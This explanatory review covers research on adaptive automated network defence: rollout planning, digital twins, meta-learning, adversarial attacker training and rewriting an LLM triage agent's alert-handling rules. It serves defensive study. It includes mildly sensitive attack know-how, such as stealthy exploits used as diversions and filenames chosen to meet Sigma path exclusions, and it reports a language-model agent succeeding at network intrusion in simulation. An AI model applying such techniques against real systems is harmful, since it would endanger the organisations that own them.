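Hammar and colleagues ran the eight virtual servers on two physical machines, with a third standing in for the gateway to the outside. To build the model, they attacked the servers with scripts for 24,386 steps of 30 seconds each and counted the alerts. They then tested the policies with and without the added background load, which began at step 200.

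| Policy | Computing time per decision | Cost, constant conditions | Cost, load added at step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 0.01 s | 168.09 | 168.09 |
| Base policy alone | 0.01 s | 106.00 | 114.48 |
| Rollout, one step ahead, no simulated steps | 0.93 s | 34.61 | 38.83 |
| Rollout, two steps ahead, 20 simulated steps | 19.31 s | 20.12 | 20.92 |
| PPO | 0.01 s | 19.71 | 49.71 |

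Before the change, PPO performed as well as rollout on average but much less consistently, with a standard deviation of 9.32 across five evaluations, compared with 0.45 for rollout. The researchers often had to restart PPO's training from different random seeds to get a good policy. The base policy was poor, as expected from such coarse rounding, and looking ahead reduced its cost by about four-fifths.

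After the change, the best rollout version's cost stayed almost the same, so the busier servers were not much harder to defend. PPO did badly because its policy was out of date. The results list the same 80 minutes of PPO training for both tests, so the 49.71 appears to have been measured before any retraining. It reflects the harm from adapting slowly, and a retrained PPO policy might well have caught up.

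Adaptation took 19 seconds with rollout and more than 30 minutes with PPO on the same computer, but the 19 seconds covers only computing one decision with a model that is already correct. Updating the model can take far longer. The original 24,386 steps would take about eight and a half days if run one after another. Re-estimating a single number is quicker, but estimating a false-alert rate of about 0.4 to within 5 percentage points still takes roughly 370 independent checks of a healthy server, or about three hours at one check every 30 seconds. During that time, the software would be acting on the old rate or a rough estimate of the new one.

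### CAGE-2 without working decoys

CAGE-2 is a harder test because it is larger. Hammar and colleagues reduced its states to 427,500 combinations of three facts: where the attacker is, which machine it is aiming for and which decoys are in place. Computing the base policy took eight and a half minutes. They used the B-line attacker in episodes of 100 steps. In one version, every decoy stopped working at step 20, as if the attacker had learned to recognise them.

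| Policy | Computing time per decision | Cost, decoys work | Cost, decoys fail at step 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy alone | 0.01 s | 15.19 | 61.72 |
| Rollout, one step ahead, no simulated steps | 0.01 s | 13.32 | 58.23 |
| Rollout, two steps ahead, 20 simulated steps | 14.80 s | 13.23 | 37.89 |
| Best deep RL policy, without and with a particle filter | 0.01 s | 13.69 and 13.31 | 57.45 and 56.45 |
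| Tree search designed for CAGE-2 | 30 s | 13.32 | 38.71 |

While the decoys work, the extra simulation barely helps, because a policy prepared in advance is already about as good as any known method. Once the decoys fail, the simulation cuts the cost by about a third. The tree search, which also plans ahead with a model before each action, does about equally well if it has 30 seconds per decision. The advantage therefore seems to come from planning with a current model, and several planning methods may be able to achieve it. Even with the best of them, the cost is almost three times what it was before the decoys failed, because a better plan can't replace them.

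In a simulator, researchers know when the decoys fail and can change the model to match. A defender on a real network may not find out, because a decoy that an attacker recognises and avoids produces no alert, just like a decoy on a network with no attacker. The software could go on relying on decoys that no longer protect anything until an investigation or a report from another organisation revealed the problem.

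### Relearning from a running copy

An earlier framework from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden also automates the updating. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *An Online Framework for Adapting Security Policies in Dynamic IT Environments*, use a "digital twin", a copy of the system that runs the same important software on virtual machines, with simulated customers and attackers. Scripts can attack the twin without harming anyone, and unlike a simulator such as CAGE-2, it produces real logs and alerts.

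Three processes run in parallel. The first attacks the twin, tries out the current policy and records what happens. The second takes the latest 50 recordings and estimates how many alerts to expect with and without an intruder. The third uses those estimates to simulate many attacks quickly and learns a new policy by RL. The twin then tests the new policy and, if the results are good enough, sends it to the real system.

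Hammar and Stadler ran this loop for 50 hours on a copy of a 31-machine network, with five twins collecting data at once. The numbers of customers and harmless alerts rose and fell in waves. The framework replaced the model and the policy every 10 minutes. Its performance stayed close to that of an ideal defender who knows exactly when each intrusion begins. An otherwise similar method that never updated its policy got worse as the load changed.

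The policies were simple. The best policy for this problem consists of a few thresholds on the belief, each of which triggers one defensive step, such as dropping suspicious traffic. An engineer could read a change to these thresholds in seconds, but the framework doesn't require this. The only check is the test in the twin, where the attacker breaks in at a random moment and then runs commands from a fixed list, so a new policy that can't handle some other attack would still pass.

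The evaluation also took place in the twins, with no separate live network to protect. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes the current version of the platform and its full procedure: define the target system, build its twin, collect data, estimate a model, learn a policy in simulation, test it in the twin and deploy it. Across four kinds of defence, the learned policies did only slightly worse in the twin than in simulation. But Hammar still has not deployed them on a production network, "for safety and operational reasons".

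### How wrong the model can be

No model of a network is perfect, so a great deal depends on how quickly the benefits shrink as errors grow. Hammar gives a worst-case answer. If the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most δ in total, the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most

δγβ/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and β the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the limit is 99. The largest total anyone could earn is 100, so in the worst case a very small error makes the prediction worthless.

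The results were much better in practice, in the one case that Hammar tested. In the twin, an attack succeeded with probability 0.01 at each step. The simulator used other values, and the further they were from 0.01, the worse it predicted the policy's performance. Yet the policies trained in these faulty simulators did almost as well in the twin as before. This makes sense because a defender only has to rank the available actions correctly, and the ranking can stay correct despite large errors in the predicted costs. In the single-server example above, any belief over about 17% leads to the same decision. However, the test varied only one probability in one task, with five evaluations per setting.

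Misidentifying the kind of attack under way can be more damaging. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers at first took it for a version of Petya, which locked files and demanded payment, and many organisations followed their usual procedures for such extortion. But NotPetya was designed to destroy, and the mistake delayed effective responses in a way that better estimates of Petya's behaviour would not have prevented.

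To handle this uncertainty, the 2024 method assigns a probability to each of several candidate models and updates the probabilities as alerts arrive. At each step it draws one candidate at random according to those probabilities and plans by rollout as if it were correct. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if conditions don't change, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates that best fit the observations, even if none of the candidates is correct.

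In simulations, the defender's cost rose as its assumptions became less accurate. Given two candidates for the number of customers, the software identified the right one after 18 steps. It took longer with more candidates, and when the true number changed at every step, it never settled on an answer. In a test on the twin, the share of harmless traffic that set off high-priority alerts jumped from 5% to 30%. The software adapted, but the researchers had given it only two candidates, one of which described the new conditions exactly. On a real network, somebody would have to think of the right candidate beforehand.

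Hammar wrote or co-wrote all these studies, and they largely share one method for building twins, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Who updates the model

With rollout, the defence's behaviour can change every time the model changes, even if the base policy stays the same for months. An organisation that reviewed only changes to the stored policy would then have nothing to review, and whoever updated the model would decide what the defence does.

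An engineer can make some updates by hand. Hammar and colleagues note that a new service or network link can be added directly to the model's structure, whereas subtler changes, such as a shift in the pattern of alerts, may require statistical estimation. They leave a more principled way of making those estimates to future work. If an organisation decides that outages matter more than it had assumed, someone can also raise the cost assigned to them, and rollout will use the new value at the next step.

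These inputs need different kinds of review. Software could use logs to detect a change in the false-alert rate and propose a new value with the evidence, but logs can't show how much an outage matters to the organisation. Assumptions about the attacker are the hardest to check, because most attacks leave few measurements until they succeed. The rollout method also assumes that the attacker's strategy doesn't respond to the policy. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) drops that assumption by training both sides against each other.

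Some newer methods automate more of the work. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (Hammar and Stadler, 2025) describes software that updates its model of a system by experimenting on it while it runs. The software might briefly lower a web service's processor limit, measure how much more slowly the service responds, and then restore the limit. Passive monitoring can't replace such experiments because it covers only the conditions that happen to arise. The software chooses each experiment by weighing what it would learn against the disruption it would cause. People still have to specify which variables affect which others, and the method was tested on response times, not attacks. A security team that adopted the idea would have to decide whether software may disturb a working service just to improve its own model.

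*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) combines rollout with a language model. Rollout selects which server to repair first, the language model generates the commands, and a digital twin tests them before they reach the real system. On a five-server testbed with three attack scenarios, this cut recovery time by 15.1% on average compared with leading language models working alone. The test can catch a command that fails or breaks a service. It offers less protection against a misunderstanding of the attack, because the twin has to reproduce the attack to test the response. Gao and colleagues write that an accurate simulator of the target system is "rarely available in practice".

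In a related design, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), the defence infers the sequence of steps the attacker took, then plans using a model derived from that inference. A mistaken inference, or measurements that an attacker had corrupted, would therefore affect the whole plan, including which machines the defence treats as safe.

In Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*, Hammar calls completely autonomous incident response in the next few years "unrealistic", because networks, attacks and regulations differ between organisations. He expects operators to guide and validate the system instead. For a rollout defence, they would have to validate the model too. An operator who saw only "false-alert rate: 0.2 → 0.4" might approve the change as routine maintenance, but might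 examine it more closely if shown a list of last week's restorations that the new rate would have prevented, especially if one of them had removed a real intruder.

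## Preparing a policy for new attacks

Rollout can respond to a new attack only once its model includes that attack. Two other approaches are meant to prepare the policy beforehand. Meta-learning trains the policy on many kinds of attack so that it can learn the next one from a few examples. Adversarial training trains it against a simulated attacker that also learns, so that it faces attacks nobody scripted. With either approach, someone still has to describe in advance roughly what a new attack could look like.

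### Learning where to start

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known form of meta-learning, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), for image recognition, curve fitting and RL. MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces its loss. The loss measures how badly the model performs, and in RL it is the negative of the total reward.

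Let θ stand for the numbers that define the policy, and let each training task i (here, one kind of attack) have its own loss Lᵢ. The inner loop adapts a copy of the policy to a single task:

θᵢ′ = θ − η∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The outer loop then moves the starting point that all the copies share:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

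where β is a second step size and the gradient is with respect to the original θ. The losses in the sum belong to the adapted copies. MAML therefore looks for a policy that does well after an update, even if it does poorly before.

In RL the software has to estimate the gradient from practice, because it has no formula for how the network will respond to its actions. For each kind of attack, it plays some episodes with the current policy, uses them to update a copy, and plays fresh episodes with the copy to measure how much the update helped. Once training ends and a new attack arrives, only the inner loop runs. Finn and colleagues point out that every further update needs new episodes, because the old ones came from an earlier version of the policy.

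### A policy with one number

Suppose a policy consists of a single number θ, each kind of attack has its own best setting c, and the loss is (θ − c)². The gradient is 2(θ − c), so one update with a step size of 0.25 moves θ halfway to c.

If the past attacks had best settings of 0, 1 and 2, the outer loop settles on θ = 1. Now a new attack arrives with c = 3. The update gives

1 − 0.25 × 2 × (1 − 3) = 2

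and the loss falls from 4 to 1. For a more remote attack with c = 9, the same calculation gives 5.

| Best setting for the new attack | Loss before | θ after one update | Loss after | Updates needed to bring the loss down to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 64 | 5 | 16 | 3 |

The update removes three-quarters of the loss in both cases, but the remote attack still causes a loss of 16, four times what the nearby attack would have caused without any adaptation. Past incidents help to the extent that the new attack resembles them, and with a neural network nobody can tell in advance how distant the new attack is.

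In this example MAML simply finds the average of the past settings. Its result differs from that of ordinary training when some attacks are easier to adapt to than others. Suppose there is a fourth past attack with loss 2(θ − 6)². Its gradient is 4(θ − 6), so one update lands exactly on 6 from any starting point. The fourth attack therefore has no effect on the outer loop, which stays at 1. Ordinary training, which minimises the loss without any update, would give that attack double weight and settle on 3. After adaptation, MAML's starting point is better, with a total loss of 0.5 over the four attacks compared with 3.5. Before adaptation it is worse, with a loss of 50 on the fourth attack alone, compared with 18. A defence that starts from a meta-learned policy may therefore be weakest in the first minutes of an attack, before it has updated.

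The policy also needs feedback to update from. A defender on a live network can't measure its own loss directly, so someone would probably have to reproduce the new attack in a simulator or digital twin before the inner loop could run.

### A threshold for resetting accounts

Ge, Li and Zhu (2023), in *Scenario-Agnostic Zero-Trust Defense with Explainable Threshold Policy*, applied meta-learning to a defence policy that consists of one number, a threshold. The defender watches a user account that an attacker may have taken over and keeps a trust score, its belief that the account is still in legitimate hands. When the score falls below the threshold, the defender resets the account. The defender incurs a penalty of 15 for each step it leaves a hijacked account alone, 10 for resetting a hijacked account, and 3 for resetting a legitimate one.

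A scenario is a set of probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker takes over a legitimate account in one step. Ge and colleagues varied that chance between 0 and 0.7 and drew 1,000 training scenarios from each of five distributions, which ranged from mostly well-protected systems to mostly vulnerable ones. They then compared two defenders on new scenarios from the same distribution. For each scenario, one defender started from the meta-learned threshold and updated it once. The other always used the best threshold for the average scenario.

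| Average chance of takeover per step | Cost with one update | Cost with the fixed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 18.98 | 19.07 |
| 0.15 | 22.69 | 23.63 |
| 0.35 | 29.10 | 29.45 |
| 0.55 | 30.63 | 31.51 |
| 0.65 | 31.25 | 32.01 |

The savings range from 0.5% to 4%. Each is an average over 50 runs, and the runs vary enough that the savings in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, which varied how well the attacker hides, the largest saving was 6.5%. The update also worked best for scenarios close to the training average, as expected from the one-number example.

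The paper describes adaptation from a few observations of the new scenario. But its algorithm finds the gradient by simulating that scenario with the threshold slightly higher and slightly lower, which requires knowing the scenario's probabilities. A defender who knew them could search directly for the best threshold, an option the cost tables leave out. The method is still attractive because people can read the result. An engineer can see that an update raised the minimum trust score from, say, 0.6 to 0.7, and could limit in advance how far an update may move it.

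Ge and colleagues also trained a "robust" threshold that minimises the worst-case cost instead of the average. For this test they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Test scenarios | Fixed threshold | Meta-learned | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix based on ATT&CK | 28.89 | 27.89 | 32.11 |
| Worst-case mix | 36.18 | 33.75 | 32.48 |

The robust threshold does 4% better than the meta-learned one in the worst case and 15% worse otherwise. The data behind this comparison are only counts of the techniques the catalogue lists for each attack group, though Ge and colleagues present it as a test on real attack data. They used the spread of those counts to represent the spread of attackers' stealth. A group with many known techniques may be good at hiding, or may just have left more evidence for researchers to catalogue.

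Researchers do not appear to have tested a meta-learned defence policy on records of real incidents. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, still recommend MAML for defending mobile networks because, they argue, it prepares defenders for zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) with minimal retraining. They propose a design but report no test of it, and Zhu also co-authored the 2023 study. Their claim seems too strong. A few updates might be enough if a zero-day exploit resembles past attacks in everything except the flaw it uses, but it may also be the remote case in the table above.

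### New addresses on a familiar network

Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) made the most informative recent comparison in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*. They trained software to break into a small simulated company network and steal data, using five versions of the network for training and a sixth for testing. All six had the same machines, services and firewall rules, and differed only in their network addresses.

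| Attacker | Success on the new addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Random actions | 6% |
| Deep Q-learning, no adaptation | 3% |
| Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML | 3% |
| MAML | 40% |
| Q-learning with machines described by role | 66% |
| Language-model agent, no training on the task | 95% |

Q-learning estimates the total reward each action will lead to. Another version, which took the network's state as text, succeeded every time on the training networks but never on the new one, because its encoding treated a situation as different whenever the addresses changed.

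Of the two meta-learning methods, only MAML helped. Both had the advantage of practising on the new network before the test, which the other attackers could not do. MAML played 150 practice episodes there and updated itself three times. The equivalent for a defender would be 150 attacks of the new kind, which would take 50 to 75 hours at the 20 to 30 minutes per attack that Wolk and colleagues cite for virtual machines.

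The role-based attacker needed no practice on the new network. Fixed rules replaced each address with a description such as "a controlled machine with port 22 open", which removed most of the difference between the old and new networks before learning began. In the one-number example, a good description moves the new target closer to the old ones. But the description has to keep the differences that matter. When several machines fitted the same description, the software usually picked one at random. The role-based attacker also trained on 331,000 episodes, compared with 100,000 for MAML, so extra practice may explain part of the gap between them.

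The language-model agent did best because it started with general knowledge of networks, though it used much more computing per decision. It won 250 of 263 episodes, and in 12 of its 13 losses it got stuck proposing invalid actions. The same ranking may not hold for defenders, who have to notice an attack before they can respond to it. But the results suggest that a defence trained on one or two scripted attackers faces opponents that cope with an unfamiliar network far better than those scripts do.

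Meta-learning also needs varied tasks, and few organisations have suffered enough serious attacks to provide them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, faced the same shortage when training software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They used a language model to create variations of a vulnerable machine, with different operating systems, open ports and web pages, and applied MAML to those. They report that the trained software could attack machines with the same vulnerability without further training, but needed some adaptation for machines with different vulnerabilities. Defenders could expand their few incident records in the same way, but the new records would all be variations on attacks they already know.

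### Forecasting the attacker

MAML treats an attack as a fixed task, but a human attacker may change course in response to the defence. Conjectural online learning adds a forecast of what the attacker will do next. *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem that game theorists call a belief hierarchy. The best defence depends on what the attacker believes about the network, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on without end. Li and colleagues avoid this endless chain by giving the defender a finite list of strategies that the attacker might be following. These strategies might differ, for example, in how many steps ahead the attacker plans.

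The software has three parts, which run at every step:

1. The forecaster treats the strategies as the 2024 method of Hammar and colleagues treats its candidate models: it updates a probability for each one as alerts arrive and draws one at random.
2. The critic estimates what the defender's present policy would cost against the forecast.
3. The actor improves the policy by rollout, looking ahead on the assumption that the forecast is right.

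Suppose the list has two equally probable strategies (the numbers are invented). An attacker who plans one step ahead takes the nearest machine, and one who plans three steps ahead heads for the database. An alert near the database has a probability of 0.1 under the first strategy and 0.4 under the second. One such alert raises the probability of the second strategy to 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80%, so the defender will usually plan its next move to protect the database.

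The forecast can stay wrong indefinitely, even if the attacker's true strategy is on the list. The defender uses its own belief about the network to predict what the attacker would do under each strategy, but the attacker acts on different information. Given the defender's belief, a false strategy may therefore fit the alerts better than the true one. Li and colleagues prove only that the probabilities concentrate on the strategies that fit best in this sense.

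In tests on intrusion response, using measurements from a testbed with 64 virtual servers and 10 types of intrusion, the method reportedly adapted to changing attacks faster than current RL methods. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) describes a version in which the defender and the simulated attacker also revise their assumptions about the network at each step.

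A defender can also learn to recognise types of attacker without a prepared list of strategies. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained such a defender on eight virtual machines running real software, with simulated users generating traffic. Their two scripted attackers call for different responses to the same alerts. The "avoidant" attacker abandons a machine at the first sign of a trap, so a decoy is usually enough to drive it off. The "enticed" attacker carries on if the target is valuable, so the defender has to isolate the machine.

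The software learns a model of the network, with separate parts for the effects of its own actions, the activity of ordinary users and the type of attacker. It does most of its practice inside that model. A real episode takes about eight minutes, so three days of training allow only about 500 if they run one after another. Within that limit, the software's average loss per episode was about half that of two standard RL methods. But the attackers were fixed scripts, and Du and Kiekintveld expressly exclude attackers that learn.

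### An attacker that learns new moves

The second approach starts with an attacker that learns. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave new capabilities to the attacker facing two strong defenders from CAGE-2: the competition's winning entry and KEEP, which uses a neural network designed for graphs.

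The first new capability is denial of service, which floods a machine with traffic. The attacker can't make progress on that machine during the flood, so the flood is mainly useful as a diversion. The second is a stealthy exploit, which routine monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal exploit. An attacker who needs two exploits to reach the operational server would get both past the monitoring about once in 400 attempts with the normal exploit, and about four times in five with the stealthy one.

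Nobody knew the best way to use these moves, so the researchers had to train an attacker before they could retrain the defender. CAGE-2's own reward was a poor teacher for this. It pays the attacker for compromised machines and disruption but gives little credit for steps that pay off only later, such as a diversion. Potteiger and colleagues therefore built a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a goal into ordered subtasks and keeps track of whether each one is running, has succeeded or has failed. Theirs has four stages:

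1. Flood at least three of the 13 machines.
2. Get from the user computers to an enterprise server.
3. Get from there to the operational server.
4. Keep disrupting the operational server.

The attacker earns a reward for progress within each stage, and its policy receives the current stage as an input. When the flooding move was unavailable, the researchers dropped the first stage. For each case, they trained four attackers with PPO for 12,500 episodes each and kept the best. The table shows the share of steps at which that attacker disrupted the operational server over 1,000 test episodes.

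| Moves available to the attacker | Against the competition winner | Against KEEP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original moves only | 66% | 0% |
| With denial of service | 61% | 43% |
| With the stealthy exploit | 72% | 71% |
| With both | 67% | 63% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where a learned attacker with the same moves as B-line and Meander disrupted the server at two-thirds of the steps against the competition winner. B-line and Meander themselves never disrupted it under either defender. The competition winner had learned to beat those two scripts, and using the same moves in a different order was enough to defeat it. KEEP withstood the learned attacker until the new moves became available.

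The tree was responsible for most of the attacker's success. With both new moves, an attacker trained on CAGE-2's own reward managed 24% against the competition winner and 15% against KEEP. But the tree also reflects its designers' guess about what a good attack looks like. Attackers with both moves disrupted the server less often than attackers with only the stealthy exploit, probably because the tree made them flood three machines first. If they had been free to skip that stage, they could have done at least as well, so the learned attackers may not be the most dangerous possible.

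### Retraining the defender

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They did not retrain the competition winner, because its method of switching between policies doesn't fit their training procedure. The table gives KEEP's average score before and after retraining. A score of 0 is perfect.

| New moves | Learned attacker | B-line | Meander |
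| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −42.1 → −35.9 | −14.9 → −17.8 | −16.8 → −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 → −21.3 | −14.9 → −19.1 | −16.8 → −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 → −55.2 | −14.9 → −24.9 | −16.8 → −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 → −39.7 | −14.9 → −21.2 | −16.8 → −18.8 |

Retraining removed more than 90% of the losses to attackers with new moves. Disruption of the operational server fell to zero in every case except the stealthy exploit alone, where it fell from 71% of steps to 8%.

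The retrained defender did worse against the old attackers every time. Its penalties rose by 12% to 67%, though Potteiger and colleagues call the decline marginal. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how common the new attack is. In the stealthy-exploit case, retraining cuts the penalty by about 702 points when the new attacker appears and adds 10 when B-line does. It lowers the average penalty if more than about one attack in 70 is of the new kind. If both new moves are available, about one in 140 is enough. These thresholds are easy to meet if the new attack is real, but they are a reason not to retrain for every attack someone can imagine.

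The scores after retraining were measured against the same attacker the defender had practised against. The study doesn't report training a second attacker against the retrained defender, so nobody knows how long the improvement would last once attackers adapted. In the first row of the earlier table, a fresh attacker defeated a defender that had looked nearly perfect, which is a reason for caution.

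Continuing the contest for more rounds may not solve the problem, because the two sides may never settle on stable policies. If an attacker can target server A or server B and the defender can guard only one, an attacker trained against a defender that guards A learns to attack B. The retrained defender guards B, the next attacker returns to A, and each new policy beats only its latest opponent. If the servers are equally valuable, guarding each half the time ends the cycle, because the attacker then gains nothing by switching. A situation in which neither side can do better by changing its policy alone is called a Nash equilibrium. Farooq and Zhu warn that learning on both sides can cycle even when an equilibrium exists. Keeping old attackers in the training mixture, as Potteiger and colleagues did with B-line and Meander, makes the defender less likely to forget how to beat them.

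Earlier studies, including Hammar and Stadler's, have trained attackers and defenders together. Potteiger and colleagues note that the methods they reviewed keep the attacker's set of moves fixed. Their own method can extend the set, but only with moves that a person has specified. Before training began, someone had to think of a stealthy exploit, decide that monitoring would catch it 10% of the time, program its effects into the simulator and design the tree by hand. The attacker could discover new ways to combine these moves, but it could not invent new ones. An organisation might add moves based on reports of attacks elsewhere, but retraining would then begin only after others had fallen victim to the new technique.

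## Rewriting alert-handling rules from analysts' past decisions

A SOC already has a record of the alerts its analysts handled and the decision they made on each. Some researchers use this record to revise the written rules that a language-model agent follows when it triages alerts. Software compares the agent's verdicts with the analysts' decisions and then rewrites the rules, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

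*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, and East China Normal University. The rules, called a "skill", are a document of a few thousand words containing core principles, a triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. The agent reads an alert, can use read-only tools to look up file hashes, machine details and threat intelligence, and then recommends dismissing or escalating the alert.

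### How this compares with reinforcement learning

This loop is closer to supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, than to RL. It resembles RL in that the agent and its rules together form a policy, disagreements with the analysts serve as feedback, and the software tries revisions and keeps those that do better. But a reward in RL measures only how well the chosen action turned out, whereas the analysts' decisions provide an answer for every alert. There are also no delayed consequences to learn about, because dismissing one alert in a set of old records doesn't change the next.

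Researchers can still apply RL to such one-step decisions. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, trained a PPO policy for triage with the discount factor set to 0 and tested it on 74,909 alerts from a working SOC. They grouped similar alerts into 503 clusters, and the policy's top 298 clusters contained no harmless alerts. But about half of the 10,487 individual alerts it ranked highest were harmless, which is no better than picking at random. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider the cluster-level result the valid one, because many alerts have identical features. Their constraint limits wasted analyst time but not missed threats. The top clusters cover about 11,000 alerts, and the test set has 37,205 threats, so more than 26,000 threats lie outside them.

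Rewriting rules also allows feedback in words, such as "wrong, because the program had no valid signature", which suggests a correction and so helps a learner much more than "wrong" alone. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method based on this idea. A language model reads a record of what went wrong, proposes new instructions and tests them. On six tasks, none of them alert triage, GEPA averaged 54.9 points with a small language model, compared with 48.9 for GRPO, an RL method that changes the model's weights. GEPA also used fewer trial runs per task, about 3,900 against GRPO's 24,000, but GRPO did better on competition mathematics.

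Repeated rewriting can also lose information from earlier versions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that maintained a long set of notes for a benchmark of tasks in common applications such as email. At one step the model condensed 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The paper's method, ACE, instead keeps a list of short entries and makes small edits to it. The same kind of loop can maintain other defences. For example, *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded failures to rewrite the safeguards around AI agents.

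### From past alerts to a set of rules

GEPA and ACE work towards a general score, in which a missed threat can be offset by enough correct dismissals. REFINE instead looks for the skill with

the highest accuracy, subject to recall = 1.0 on past alerts

Recall here is the share of threats that the agent escalates, and accuracy is the share of all alerts on which it agrees with the analysts. Once recall is 1.0, accuracy can rise only if the agent dismisses more harmless alerts. The software proceeds as follows:

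1. **First draft.** A language model reads all 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions, looks for what separates threats from harmless alerts, and writes a skill. Its instructions require positive evidence of harmlessness before a dismissal and forbid fixed lists of trusted programs.
2. **Sampling.** The software picks an existing skill and draws five alerts. It prefers threats that the skill missed, then false alarms, then alerts that the skill handled correctly.
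3. **Revision.** The language model sees the agent's reasoning on those five alerts, with feedback on each mistake, and revises the skill. It can do this up to three times. A revision counts only if recall on the five alerts doesn't fall and either recall or accuracy improves.
4. **First gate.** The software keeps the most accurate revision that catches every threat among the five. If there is none, it abandons the attempt.
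5. **Full test.** The surviving skill runs on all 100 past alerts and can join a pool of candidates. The pool has room for imperfect skills that handle some alerts especially well.
6. **Final gate.** After 1,000 single-alert runs of the agent, the software returns the most accurate skill in the pool with recall 1.0 on all 100 alerts.

The gates matter because the search is biased towards dismissing alerts. When the software picks a skill to revise, it favours those with high scores. A correct dismissal earns 3 points, a correct escalation 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed threat −1. Missing one more threat therefore lowers the score by 2, while dismissing one more harmless alert raises it by 3. Without the gates, a skill that missed more threats could still score higher by dismissing more harmless alerts.

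### Eight drafts for one kind of alert

Chen and colleagues publish one complete run for NTLM-Hash alerts, which flag suspicious access to LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. Eight of the 100 past alerts were threats.

| Draft | Revised from | Accuracy | Threats caught | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.56 | 8 of 8 | First draft from all past alerts |
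| 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 6 of 8 | Dismisses programs that meet four conditions for trust |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 7 of 8 | Fits its own five alerts but few others |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 | Escalates nearly everything |
| 4 | 0 | 0.91 | 7 of 8 | Looks at behaviour before single clues; escalates unfamiliar programs |
| 5 | 4 | 0.94 | 7 of 8 | Trusts a valid signature combined with the vendor's usual folder |
| 6 | 5 | 0.87 | 8 of 8 | Escalates signed programs whose identity details are missing |
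| 7 | 5 | 0.91 | 8 of 8 | Tightens the conditions for trust instead |

Drafts 2 and 3 were right on all five alerts that prompted them but wrong on nearly four-fifths of the full set, so the full test is necessary. The rules swung back and forth from draft 1 to draft 3, as Long and Evans found human-written rules do, but faster.

Draft 5 had the highest score but failed the final gate because it missed one threat, so draft 7 was selected instead. Draft 7 was a revision of draft 5, and would not have been produced under a rule that discarded every imperfect draft immediately.

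The trust conditions in drafts 1, 5 and 7 work like the exclusions people add to detection rules, so an attacker who can meet one avoids the alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U found that any unprivileged program could meet 64.1% of the Sigma exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right filename. A valid signature is harder to fake, but REFINE's gate checks a new exclusion only against old attacks, which weren't designed to exploit it.

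### Fallback and relearning

If no skill in the pool reaches recall 1.0, REFINE returns nothing and analysts continue to triage every alert of that kind. The organisation saves no work, but its protection is no worse than before. This fallback applies only when the skills miss threats in the past alerts, so a skill that catches all of those but misses new ones still goes into use.

Two triggers are meant to deal with that. The safety trigger starts a new round of learning if people recheck a sample of the alerts the agent dismissed and find even one missed threat. The timeliness trigger starts a new round when accuracy drops significantly, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average, even if nobody has found a missed threat.

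The safety trigger can be slow. If analysts recheck 5% of dismissals (an illustrative figure) and recognise every threat they see, the agent will have dismissed 20 threats on average by the time they find one. Accuracy is also hard to monitor because nobody rechecks the other dismissals.

After either trigger, REFINE writes a new skill from the latest alerts instead of adding to the old one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a malicious address whose alerts analysts used to escalate. Once the firewall blocks the address, those alerts are harmless, and the old rule would waste analysts' time. Starting afresh also discards old exclusions, which people rarely remove. But a lesson from a rare attack can disappear if no similar attack falls within the new window. None of the published experiments includes a round of relearning, so they don't test the triggers.

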